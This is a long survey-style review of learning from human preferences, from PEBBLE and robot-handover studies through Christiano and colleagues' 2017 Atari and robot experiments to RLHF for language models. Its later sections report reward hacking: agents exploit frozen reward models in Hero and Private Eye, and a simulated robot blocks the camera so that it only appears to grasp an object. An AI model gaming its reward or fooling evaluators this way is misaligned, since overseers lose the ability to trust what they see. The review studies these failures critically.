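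Wirth and colleagues conclude that elaborate exploration may be unnecessary if the policy changes slowly enough. That fits the later success of random queries drawn from an agent's most recent attempts. But the competing algorithms differed from theirs in several ways, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of exploration.

### Exploring first and relabelling later

PEBBLE applies the same kind of reuse to neural networks. Christiano and colleagues chose learning algorithms that discard attempts after each policy update, because scores from an old reward model can mislead the agent. Lee and colleagues instead used soft actor-critic, which stores the agent's steps and learns from them repeatedly. Whenever the reward model changes, PEBBLE relabels all the stored steps with new rewards. The 2016 method had already done this on small problems, but its paper didn't test how much relabeling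 helped.

PEBBLE is also the 2021 method that has the agent explore before anyone answers a query. For the first 10,000 steps, its only reward is for reaching unfamiliar states:

r(s) = log ‖s − s_k‖,

where s_k is the k-th nearest state in the agent's memory. A state far from everything the agent has seen earns a high reward, and one in a crowded region earns little.

In the main experiments, a program answered the queries using the true reward. With 1,400 answers, PEBBLE matched soft actor-critic trained directly on that reward on three simulated walking and running tasks. A person taking four seconds per answer would need just over an hour and a half to give that many. A version of Christiano and colleagues' method with a newer learning algorithm fell short of the same algorithm trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 answers. PEBBLE also matched soft actor-critic on six simulated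 robot-arm tasks.

Lee and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately on a four-legged robot. Relabelling improved performance considerably, and the initial exploration improved it further. Choosing uncertain queries instead of random ones helped on this robot but not on the two simpler walking and running tasks.

The only people who trained agents were the researchers, who watched one-second clips for at most an hour per behaviour. They taught a cart to swing a pole with 50 answers and a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200. They also produced a backflip. With another 200 answers, they taught a two-legged robot to walk on both legs. The same robot had earned the maximum score while walking on one leg when it was trained on the benchmark's own reward.

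The one-legged walk also casts doubt on the main experiments. The synthetic evaluator scored walking with the same reward that gave the maximum score to a robot on one leg, so an agent can get the best possible score on this benchmark without walking the way a person would choose.

### Handing over a bottle

Kupcsik and colleagues had people train a real robot, a seven-joint KUKA arm with a three-fingered hand. The robot held out a 1.5-litre water bottle, and a camera system tracked the receiver's hand as it approached. After each handover, the receiver either compared it with another or rated it from 1 to 10.

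The robot didn't have to learn every motor command. An existing controller moved the arm, and the algorithm adjusted seven of its settings:

- the distances at which the robot starts and stops following the hand by camera;
- the arm's stiffness in three directions, and its resistance to rotation;
- how readily the fingers open as the receiver takes the bottle's weight.

The policy chose these settings based on the speed of the receiver's hand. It started with the same average settings for every speed and could learn to vary them.

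A Gaussian process estimated the utility of each combination of settings and hand speed. It learned from both ratings, which give evidence about one handover's utility, and comparisons, which give evidence about the difference in utility between two. The algorithm used it to predict the utility of many new combinations without running them on the arm, then updated the policy from these predictions. A limit on relative entropy kept each new policy close to the last, as in the 2016 method of Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann.

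The robot made 40 handovers before the first policy update and ten more before each later one. Over five complete training runs, the average estimated utility rose from 6.8 to about 8 on the ten-point scale. In the original results, it levelled off after 80 handovers, or about five updates. The 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues mistakenly places the plateau after 80 updates, which would have required 830 handovers per run.

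The learned settings make physical sense. The arm became less stiff horizontally and turned more easily with the receiver's hand. For a hand moving at one metre per second, it also became much less stiff vertically, which reduced the force on the receiver. The fingers held on until the person supported about 80% of the bottle's weight, compared with 50% at the start. When the receiver's hand moved slowly, the best handovers took 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, while in the worst, the robot held on to the bottle for one or two seconds.

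The improvement in the score is less convincing than these changes, because the score is the model's own estimate from the receivers' feedback. A blind test in which new people rated the original and final controllers would be stronger evidence. Kupcsik and colleagues acknowledge that they used one object and a small number of people. The hands in their experiments typically moved at no more than one metre per second, a slow walking pace, although they present the task as serving marathon runners.

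Receivers mostly gave ratings when a handover was very good or very bad. Comparisons may therefore have been most useful for the handovers in between, but Wirth and colleagues note in their survey that the number of comparisons is unclear. They also doubt that the approach would work for policies with many more settings, because a Gaussian process would then need far more handovers.

In *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) used preference learning and 1,000 recorded handovers between people to train a robot to hand over objects. In user studies, handovers were more comfortable and took significantly less time when the robot adjusted to people's movements than when it assumed they were standing still. This is good evidence for adapting to a moving person, but the comparison doesn't show how much the preference learning contributed.

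### Carrying eggs, knives and water

A robot can avoid most physical trials if it only has to choose among planned movements. In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (2013), Jain, Wojcik and colleagues used a planner to generate many paths for carrying an object past obstacles. Their algorithm learned to rank the paths, and the user could watch the best ones in a simulator before the robot moved.

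The users could correct the robot by picking a better path from those on the screen or by taking hold of the arm and moving one point of the path. The correction didn't have to be the best possible path. If the robot's path is worth 4 and the best is worth 10, a correction worth 6 closes a third of the gap. The researchers prove that if users close at least a fraction α of the gap on average, the robot's average shortfall after T corrections is at most proportional to 1/(α√T). Halving α therefore quadruples the number of corrections needed for the same guarantee.

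The algorithm can apply corrections to new objects because it describes objects by properties such as heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid and electronic. If a user corrects the robot for passing a glass of water over a laptop, the algorithm changes the weights for moving liquids above electronic devices, so the correction also applies to a cup of coffee above a phone. Other features describe the arm's posture, the object's tilt and jerkiness, and its distance from nearby surfaces. The researchers assumed that the robot already knew each object's properties.

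The 2013 study covered 16 tasks at a grocery checkout and used 1,300 paths that an expert had rated from 1 to 5. Jain and colleagues added 35 household tasks with 2,100 rated paths in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016). The algorithm never received these ratings, which the researchers used only to evaluate its rankings.

The measure of quality was *normalised discounted cumulative gain* (nDCG). For the top k paths,

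DCG@k = Σ lᵢ / log₂(i + 1),

where lᵢ is the expert's rating of the path in position i. Dividing by the DCG of the best possible ranking gives nDCG@k, which is 1 for a perfect order. For k = 1, it is simply the rating of the robot's first choice divided by the rating of the best path available. If the robot chooses a path rated 4 when another is rated 5, it scores 0.8.

The table gives nDCG@1, averaged over 20 rounds of feedback, for robots that started each task without earlier training.

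| Method | Checkout | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Planner without preferences | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Planner with hand-written preferences | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Learner that treats every correction as the best path | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Jain and colleagues' algorithm | 0.89 | 0.85 |

Wirth and colleagues' 2017 survey describes the household results as the ranking error after 20 rounds, but they are scores averaged over all 20 rounds, and higher is better. The average includes early rounds, when the robot had learned little, so the final rankings were probably better. The robot scored highest when the main concern was the carried object (0.93) and lowest when a person was nearby (0.78), which is also when a bad path is most dangerous.

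Seven people outside the project trained physical robots. Five each taught ten checkout tasks to Baxter, a two-armed robot, and two taught household tasks to another robot, PR2. The Baxter users needed an average of 5.5 minutes per task, making about three choices on the screen and two corrections by hand. They relied more on moving the arm as tasks became harder, because this let them fix a bad point precisely. The study shows that people can train a real robot within minutes, but it doesn't show that comparisons alone are enough for difficult movements.

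It also provides little evidence that the robots learned individual tastes. On average, the five Baxter users rated the paths they had taught 3.8 out of 5 and those taught by other users 3.6. Two users preferred the other users' paths to their own. The researchers report an average difference of 0.6, but they calculated it without regard to which paths got the higher rating.

### Answers borrowed from other tasks

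If people's preferences are so similar, a robot might also be able to reuse answers from one task in another. In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 100 human comparisons for each of two or three simulated tasks and used them to train an agent on a new task without further comparisons. They assume that people often want the same qualities, such as a direct approach and a steady grip, in different movements.

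The method first trains a network to summarise each movement as a list of numbers, then subtracts one list from the other in each comparison. A second network compresses these differences into a space where comparisons from different tasks should lie close together if people made their choices for similar reasons. A reward model learns from the same summaries.

On the new task, the agent produces its own pairs of movements and matches them with pairs from the old tasks. Each matched old pair counts as a vote for its label, with more weight for stronger matches. If 60% of the votes for a new pair favour the first movement, 30% favour the second and 10% are for a tie, the method records a preference for the first movement with a confidence of 0.6. It then multiplies this confidence by a factor that is smaller for new pairs less like the old ones, so unfamiliar movements have less influence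 on the reward model. The rest of the training uses PEBBLE, starting from the reward model for the old tasks.

The method matches groups that have the same internal distances, so two nearby pairs from an old task match two nearby pairs from the new one. But a set of points and its mirror image have the same internal distances. If "first is better" and "second is better" form mirror-image groups, swapping them gives an equally good match but reverses the labels. The generated labels were still more accurate than those of the competing methods, so other features of the data or the procedure must usually determine which group gets which label.

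In simulated robot-arm and walking tasks, PrefO2O outperformed the other preference-transfer methods, as well as one that took its labels from a vision-language model. When the old and new tasks used different robots, its performance dropped by 5 to 15 percentage points. Wang and colleagues found that movements the method treated as better tended to approach the object more and take a more direct path. The link with smoothness was weaker, although smoothness is one of the main reasons to ask people for comparisons.

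The abstract claims that PrefO2O matches or exceeds methods trained with real human feedback. But PrefGT, the strong competitor behind this claim, learned from answers that a program calculated from the true reward. The only competitor with human answers on the new task was PrefFew, which received 100 of them and did poorly. PrefFew was designed for about 10,000 answers across ten earlier tasks, so its result is weak evidence of how useful 100 answers on the new task would be to a method designed to learn from few.

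Wang and colleagues then ran the trained policies on a physical Kinova arm with seven joints. They had varied friction, mass and sensor noise in the simulator to prepare the policies for the real arm. PrefO2O stacked one cube on another in 7 of 10 trials and put an object into a container in 6 of 10. PEARL, an earlier method that matches movements without the learned summaries, succeeded in 2 stacking trials and 1 container trial.

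Ten trials per task leave a wide margin of error, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 13 successes out of 20 and 3 out of 20. The experiment tests whether a policy trained in simulation still works on a real arm. No one compared the physical arm's movements, and the trials counted only whether the cube or the object ended up in the right place, which a program could also check.

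## The 2017 experiments on Atari games and simulated robots

In a 2017 collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, Christiano and colleagues built a system that learned Atari games from the screen image and controlled simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. On most tasks, the people who answered its queries knew nothing about the algorithm. Most earlier methods had learned small tasks from a few dozen answers and a list of hand-made features. PEBBLE is a modification of the 2017 system, and PrefO2O builds on PEBBLE.

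The basic idea was not new. One conference reviewer called the paper by Christiano and colleagues a trivial extension of existing methods to larger problems, and another hesitated to accept it for much the same reason. Christiano and colleagues present scale as their main contribution. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues had, but used such short clips that the evaluators spent less than ten times as long in total.

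### Three processes at once

The system runs three processes side by side:

1. The agent acts, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. A selection program takes pairs of short clips from the agent's attempts and shows them to an evaluator.
3. A training program fits the reward model to the answers and passes the updated model to the agent.

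No process waits for the others, because the agent is far faster than the evaluators. An Atari agent trains for 50 million steps, which is about 39 days of play at 15 steps per second, but the computer finishes them in roughly a day. Evaluators who answer 5,500 queries see at most 275,000 of those steps, or 0.55%, consistent with the paper's figure of "less than 1%". The abstract by Christiano and colleagues on the conference website gives a figure of about 0.1%, which is too low for the Atari runs.

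Each clip lasted 1.5 seconds in the robot tasks and 1.7 seconds in Atari. Evaluators pressed an arrow key to choose the left clip, the right clip, a tie or "can't tell", and took three to five seconds on average. They were told to pick the clip in which better things happen and to judge only what the clip shows. For Atari, they were also told to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. Judging clips this way suits a reward model that adds up the rewards within a clip. Knox and colleagues later found that people also consider where a segment leads, so the instructions may have worked against a natural habit.

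The reward model is the average of three neural networks. Each trains on its own random resample of the answers, so the three make somewhat different mistakes. The selection program draws ten times as many pairs as it needs and keeps those on which the networks disagree most. The system shifts the scores to an average of zero and rescales them to a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. The Atari value let the researchers keep the learning settings they used with the games' real rewards.

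Queries continue throughout training but become rarer. In Atari, the evaluators first compare 500 pairs of clips from an agent that acts at random. The reward model trains on these answers before the agent learns anything, because an agent that started with an untrained reward model might settle into a bad policy for good. After T frames, the query rate is roughly proportional to

5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000),

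so it halves after 5 million frames and falls to a tenth after 45 million. The Atari reward model trains only on the latest 3,000 answers, which gives more weight to the agent's current behaviour. In the robot tasks, a quarter of all comparisons come from the random agent.

### Hiding the goal from the agent

An agent can pick up hints about its task without any evaluator. The researchers therefore blacked out the score in the Atari games, along with the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. In both the Atari games and the robot tasks, they also replaced the endings of attempts with penalties, which the agent had to learn about from comparisons. In the Atari games, the agent received no signal when it lost a life or when the game restarted.

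The standard robot rewards also penalise large motor forces. Christiano and colleagues dropped that term, because nobody can see forces in a video.

The evaluators, by contrast, had a written guide with plenty of hints. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, they were to favour movement to the right and use height as a tie-breaker. For a robot arm, they were to prefer staying at an intermediate distance from the target to being near for a while and then far. These rules are almost a reward function in words. The benchmark experiments therefore test whether people can pass on a goal that someone has already spelled out, which is easier than teaching a goal that nobody has written down.

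### Eight simulated robots

The robot tasks were balancing a single and a double pendulum, reaching for a target with an arm, and moving five robots called Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Cheetah and Ant. For each task, people answered 700 queries. The researchers compared the results with those from 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic answers and with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

With 700 answers, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks, although their training was less stable. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. Ant, a four-legged robot, did significantly better with human answers than with synthetic ones, apparently because the instructions told evaluators to prioritize standing upright. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful.

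With 1,400 synthetic answers, the agents did slightly better than agents that received the true reward. This is odd because a program generated the answers from that reward, and they contained only part of its information. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, since it also rewarded behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward. This could happen because the steps before a success often appear in the same clip and share the credit for it, in which case poor credit assignment may have helped the agents.

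One reviewer found this explanation unsatisfying and asked for a more rigorous analysis. In the published version, Christiano and colleagues added two other possible causes, the scale of the rewards and the agent's bonus for acting unpredictably. They did not run an experiment to separate the three. *Learning from human preferences*, a reimplementation of the system on GitHub, provides a little independent support for the first explanation. Its author trained a Pong agent with synthetic answers and noticed that the predicted reward seemed to rise slightly whenever the agent hit the ball, although the game gives no points for that.

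### Seven Atari games

The Atari agents needed more answers than the simulated robots and performed worse. People answered 5,500 queries per game. The paper is inconsistent about the number of synthetic answers, giving 350, 700 and 1,400, the same as for the robots, but then discussing results with 3,300.

The larger number is almost certainly right, and the smaller ones seem to come from a sentence copied from the robot experiments. The researchers used 5,500 synthetic answers per game when they tested the system with parts removed. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) lists the 2017 system's scores for 5,500 and 3,300 answers. These scores must come from synthetic answers, because they include a zero for Enduro, where the agent trained on human answers did well. Christiano and colleagues also report a Breakout score of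 50 "with enough labels", but both listed Breakout scores are 20, so there was probably a run with more than 5,500 answers.

| Game | Score, 3,300 synthetic answers | Score, 5,500 synthetic answers | Compared with training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | Equal or close |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | Worse |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | Both struggle |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | Equal or close |
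| Qbert | 5,000 | 13,000 | Close in the end, but slower |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | Close in the end, but slower |
| Space Invaders | – | – | Worse, but often passes the first level |

On most games, human answers worked about as well as the same number of synthetic answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest three possible causes for the shortfall: evaluators made mistakes, different evaluators judged the same run inconsistently, and evaluators worked at uneven hours. Uneven hours matter because when many answers arrive at once, they all concern the same phase of the agent's training.

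Qbert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colours, was the clear failure. The agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level. The researchers suspect that short clips of the game are confusing to watch. This did not affect the synthetic evaluator, which used the game's points directly.

Enduro is a car race in which the player has to overtake other cars. An agent that drives at random rarely does, so it gets little reward to learn from, and synthetic answers based on the same reward don't help much. People tended to prefer clips in which the car made any progress towards passing another. The agent trained on their answers beat the one that learned from the true reward with the same algorithm, because the answers made up for that algorithm's weak exploration. It did about as well as DQN, a different algorithm that learns the value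 of each action and didn't have this weakness.

These human results each come from a single run per task, while the other curves average five runs for the robots and three for the games. A single run is weak evidence about small differences, such as whether human answers are slightly worse than synthetic ones. One of the researchers, rather than an outside evaluator, gave the answers for the robot arm and Cheetah because time was short. Hopper's progress was irregular because a contractor departed from the usual schedule.

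### A backflip in under an hour

Christiano and colleagues also taught three behaviours for which no standard reward existed. Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 queries in less than an hour. Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 queries, also in under an hour. In Enduro, the agent learned to drive level with other cars from about 1,300 queries, though changes in the background confused it.

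OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) compares the backflip with a hand-written alternative. Members of the team spent two hours writing a reward function for it:

backward rotation · (1 + 0.3 · height + 0.1 · motor effort + 0.05 · backward speed).

Here motor effort is the sum of each joint's force multiplied by its speed. The robot flipped with this reward, but OpenAI describes the result as a lot less elegant than the flip learned from human comparisons. Whoever wrote the reward probably found the numbers 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05 by trying values and watching the robot. For the flip learned from comparisons, the evaluator spent less than an hour answering queries while the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, in which time a real robot would have fallen many times.

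These demonstrations come closest to the method's purpose but are also the least controlled part of the study. The researchers made all the comparisons themselves and present the results as videos, without a score or a blind comparison. They knew which behaviors the agent had trouble learning and may have let that influence their choices, which a contractor would not have done.

The researchers also estimated that 5,000 answers take about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari run cost about $25. They concluded that reducing human time further would already bring diminishing returns. This argument holds for Pong, which a non-expert can judge after five minutes of practice, but it would not hold for chemotherapy, because the evaluators would have to be doctors, whose time costs much more.

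### Removing one part at a time

Christiano and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the system one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They used synthetic answers throughout, 700 per robot task and 5,500 per game.

Random queries sometimes worked better than those the system chose, so its success did not depend on the selection rule. Replacing the three networks with one also made the queries random, because the rule relied on differences between the networks' predictions. The single-network version should therefore be compared with the version that used three networks and random queries. Christiano and colleagues do not discuss this result separately, but later work suggests that the system can do without the ensemble. Ibarz and colleagues used a single network after finding that ensembles slowed training and that using them to choose queries worked no better than choosing at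 random.

Another test removed the penalty on large network weights and kept only dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to prevent overfitting. The paper doesn't discuss this result either. The GitHub reimplementation also used only dropout, and left out the ensemble, the falling query rate and the allowance for random answers. Its agents still learned Pong from synthetic answers and learned to keep level with other cars in Enduro from human ones. These tests were fairly easy. The reimplementation's author shortened the Enduro races so that the weather wouldn't change, and suspected that the answers covered nearly every position of the car on the track. If so, the network may have needed to memorise more than generalise.

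The timing of the answers mattered a great deal. When they all came at the beginning of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, agents sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and the ball went back and forth endlessly in the same pattern. A likely reason is that an untrained player loses many points and wins few, so the early comparisons are mostly between losing the ball and keeping it. The Atari agents in this test had 5,000 answers instead of 5,500, a difference too small to explain this behaviour. New queries during training would correct the error, because an evaluator who saw a rally next to a winning shot would choose the shot.

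In the robot tasks, the researchers also tried single frames in place of clips, and performance dropped sharply. Matching the original results would have taken many more comparisons. The reward model learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame. Evaluators needed some time to understand what they were seeing, so cutting clips below one or two seconds saved them little time. The researchers chose roughly the shortest length at which the time to answer depended on watching time rather than this initial effort.

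The last test replaced comparisons with numerical scores. A program gave the exact total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict it by minimising the squared error. Comparisons worked much better in the robot tasks, even though exact scores carry more information. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the varying size of the rewards. If three clips are worth 100, 2 and 1, predicting 95 for the first adds 25 to the squared error, while swapping the other two adds only 2, so training focuses on the large reward. With comparisons, the swap would count as a wrong answer. In Atari, where the researchers reduced every reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better. Because a program supplied the scores, the test doesn't measure how well people grade, but the researchers also found that people gave more consistent comparisons than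 scores.

### Adding demonstrations

Comparisons provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour, and an agent can't learn from them about places it never reaches. More computing doesn't solve either problem. Ibarz and colleagues addressed both by having a professional game tester play first, then training an agent to imitate that play and improve on it using comparisons. The single tester's play totaled between about 12 minutes and an hour and a half, while the full set of 6,800 comparisons would take a person about nine hours.

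The program also uses the demonstrations to create comparisons that the evaluator doesn't have to judge. At the start, the evaluator compares 500 pairs of clips from the agent's first attempts. The program then pairs each of those 1,000 clips with a random clip of the tester's play and records the tester's clip as better.

Ibarz and colleagues kept six of the seven earlier games, dropping Space Invaders because they had no demonstrations for it. They added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where rewards are hard to find by chance. They trained their agents with synthetic answers and the free comparisons. The table compares these agents with the tester and with agents that had the same demonstrations and the true reward.

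| Game | Tester's average | Demonstrations and comparisons | Demonstrations and true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
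| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

With only about 1,000 comparisons, the combined method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. With more comparisons, it beat imitation in every game except Private Eye, where comparisons made performance much worse unless the program also generated some automatically. Without demonstrations, agents trained on comparisons made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score.

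Ibarz and colleagues describe the agents as superhuman in Pong and Enduro. That is an easy standard to meet in Pong, where the human tester lost by eight points on average. In Seaquest, the agent never learned to bring its submarine up for air. The researchers attribute this to the removal of game endings. Running out of air brought only a small penalty, and the agent more than made up for it by staying underwater and shooting for longer.

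The choice of reinforcement-learning algorithm also had a large effect. Without demonstrations, the 2018 system scored 1,600 in Enduro, where the 2017 system had scored zero, but only 3,000 in BeamRider, where the 2017 system had reached 10,000. Both systems learned their rewards in nearly the same way, so a game score is a limited measure of the quality of the feedback.

### Freezing the reward model

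Ibarz and colleagues tested whether a reward model from a successful run could be used to train a new agent. They took the best reward model for each game, stopped updating it and trained an agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than one that had learned together with its reward model, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, its predicted reward rose sharply during training while its actual score collapsed, because it had found behaviour to which the model gave too much reward.

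This is reward hacking, and it occurred even though the frozen models had already produced a good agent once. A frozen model has learned from one agent's attempts, and a new agent can reach situations that no evaluator ever judged. When the model keeps learning, evaluators see the exploit as soon as it becomes common and mark it as bad. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent hacking only with frozen models, although scores sometimes dropped temporarily during normal training too.

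The researchers conclude that fresh feedback works against reward hacking in Atari. The evidence supports this when evaluators can recognise the exploit. Fresh feedback does not prevent reward hacking when the behaviour looks right to them, as with a robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

### Wrong answers and well-meant ones

Agents trained on human answers scored higher than those trained on synthetic answers only in BeamRider, and clearly lower in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Random mistakes explain part of the gap, since the evaluators got between 5% and 10% of their answers wrong. When a program made deliberate mistakes at such rates, scores fell little in most games but considerably in Montezuma's Revenge. Rewards are rare in that game, so few answers are informative and each wrong one does more harm.

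The rest of the gap seems to come from evaluators who were trying to help. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game doesn't deduct points for dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they favoured hitting the ball over scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop because the restart gave it an easy hit. Ibarz and colleagues also saw evaluators favour clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction, which trapped agents in repetitive, pointless movements.

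In the 2017 study, the same kind of help had improved the results for Ant and Enduro. The two findings are compatible because preferring upright robots or catching up with other cars happened to encourage behaviour that served the real goal, while preferring to touch the ball did not. But an evaluator usually can't tell in advance whether such a preference will help.

Most of the 2018 experiments used a synthetic evaluator, which worried a reviewer for the NIPS conference (2018). The reviewer feared that the evaluator's answers simply help the agent reconstruct the game's own reward, a signal that tasks without a built-in reward lack. The reviewer also asked whether people's time would be better spent on extra demonstrations than on comparisons. The study partly answers this question, since its results were similar with half of the demonstrations and with all of them, so more of the same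 play would probably have added little.

### From games to language models

In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the design to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. A language model writes several continuations or summaries, people choose the best, a reward model learns from their choices, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model. OpenAI then used this approach to improve summaries in 2020 and to train InstructGPT to follow instructions in 2022. OpenAI used the same kind of training for ChatGPT, and the name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" became widely known along with ChatGPT.

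The agent no longer starts from random behaviour, because a pretrained language model already writes fluent text. This removes much of the exploration problem that Ibarz and colleagues needed demonstrations to address. People now compare complete answers to the same prompt instead of clips that begin in different situations. This makes comparisons fairer, but the reward model typically gives one score for a whole answer, so the reinforcement-learning algorithm must determine which words were responsible for it.

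The other main change is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward model's score, π the current policy and π₀ the starting model, the agent receives

r(x, y) − β · ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

If β = 0.1 and training has made an answer 20 times as likely as it was at first, the penalty is 0.1 · ln 20 = 0.30, so the answer has to score at least 0.30 higher to be worth the change. The average penalty over the trained policy's answers equals β times the KL divergence between the trained and initial policies, as in the game Munos and colleagues studied.

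The penalty partly replaces the fresh queries used in Atari. Developers of language models often collect comparisons in large batches, so the reward model stays frozen for long stretches, a setup that went wrong in Hero and Private Eye. The penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model, so its answers stay similar to those that people have judged. This limits how far the policy can exploit errors in the reward model but doesn't correct them.

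Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers on 60,000 comparisons, about eleven times as many as people gave for an Atari game. The models learned to copy whole sentences from the article and skip irrelevant introductions. The evaluators rated these summaries very highly, but the researchers warned that the models might be exploiting rules of thumb the evaluators relied on.

Other researchers found the method hard to reproduce. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), which reproduces OpenAI's work on summaries, attributes this to small implementation details that can disrupt training, the difficulty of judging long answers, and slow experiments. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is the reinforcement-learning algorithm that replaced those used in the 2017 experiments. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* reproduces OpenAI's earlier code for adjusting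 a model's style and closely matches its learning curves.

By 2026, researchers had found replacements for most parts of the 2017 design. In robotics, UBP2 still trains several reward models and requests comparisons as the agent learns, while SP3O uses no reward model. For language models, direct preference optimisation, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on comparisons, much as contrastive preference learning does for robots. Developers also use other language models as evaluators, and for mathematics and programming they can often reward an answer for passing an automatic check. Human comparisons remain most useful where no such check exists, as with tone or helpfulness. AI companies publish too little about their current models for outsiders to tell how much of the training still depends on human comparisons.

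## How far human judgements can be relied on

Human comparisons are most useful where no automatic check exists, but without a check it is also hard to tell whether the comparisons are right. Preference-based methods assume that an evaluator's answers reveal, at least on average, what the evaluator wants. This assumption can fail in four ways:

- *Random slips*: the evaluator knows which behaviour is better but presses the wrong key or looks away.
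- *Systematic bias*: the evaluator's answers lean the same way every time, for example towards hitting the ball in Pong when the goal is to score.
- *Disagreement*: evaluators want different things, so their pooled answers may describe none of them.
- *Misleading appearances*: the evaluator wants the right thing but cannot see that the behaviour fails to provide it.

Collecting more answers reduces the effect of random slips, which tend to cancel out. It doesn't correct a bias or a misleading view, because the new answers contain the same mistake. When evaluators disagree, more answers only give a more precise estimate of an average that may suit nobody.

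### Behaviour that only looks right

In its 2017 account of the experiments with DeepMind, OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators wanted the robot to grasp the object and answered honestly, but their answers rewarded it for appearing to do so.

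The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth. OpenAI says this dealt with the problem but gives no figures. The fix also depended on someone noticing the trick. A synthetic evaluator would not have made the evaluators' mistake, because it can read the positions of the hand and the object from the simulator.

People may also reject good behaviour because it looks bad. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared robot movements, and in some pairs most of them preferred the one with the lower true return because the other looked clumsy or indirect. These choices were wrong if only the result matters, but if the robot will work among people, the volunteers may have noticed something that the reward leaves out. The study can't show how often people depart from the reward, because the screen displayed each segment's true return as a tiebreaker,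 which probably made the volunteers depart from it less often.

### Comparing and rating

Christiano and colleagues found that people gave more consistent comparisons than scores. More detailed evidence comes from crowd work outside reinforcement learning. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) describes experiments in which people either gave numerical answers or compared options directly. The researchers converted the numerical answers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher. These converted comparisons very often contained more errors than the direct ones, and the numerical answers typically took longer to give. This suggests that people don't compare two options by first scoring each in their heads, because the converted comparisons should then have been as accurate as the direct ones.

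*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) reanalysed six experiments of this kind, each with between 388 and 1,000 answers. It found stronger evidence that direct and converted comparisons differ for the more subjective tasks, such as judging search results or advertising taglines. These are also closer to the tasks people use preference-based learning for. But the evidence consists of p-values, which depend on the number of answers as well as the size of the difference.

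Scores carry more information than comparisons, but people's standards differ from person to person and drift over time. According to *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), comparisons therefore give more accurate estimates only if they are not too noisy.

Comparisons can also take more work than ratings. For *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016), about 600 crowd workers judged ten paintings by comparing all 45 pairs, by rating each from one to five stars, and by giving each any positive whole number. Each worker then saw the three resulting rankings and chose the one that best matched their taste. The ranking from comparisons got 243 votes, or about 40%, a modest advantage over the third expected by chance, and it required 45 judgements instead of 10.

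Videos are closer to what an agent's evaluator sees. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), people judged how human-like a speaker's animated gestures looked, and they finished each page about six seconds faster with comparisons than with ratings. The two methods gave only moderately similar results, with a rank correlation of 0.44. People can agree much more often on easy material. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people compared how well captions matched their images, and any two of them agreed on 95% of the pairs on average. Many of those pairs combined a very good match with a very bad one, so the figure is weak evidence of how often people agree on close calls.

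### The case for ratings

In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023), 20 participants trained simulated robots, each spending 30 minutes rating single clips as good or bad and 30 minutes comparing pairs, in random order. They gave 14.03 ratings a minute but 8.7 comparisons. They found comparing more demanding and more discouraging, although they liked the two methods equally. The agents trained on ratings did at least as well as those trained on comparisons.

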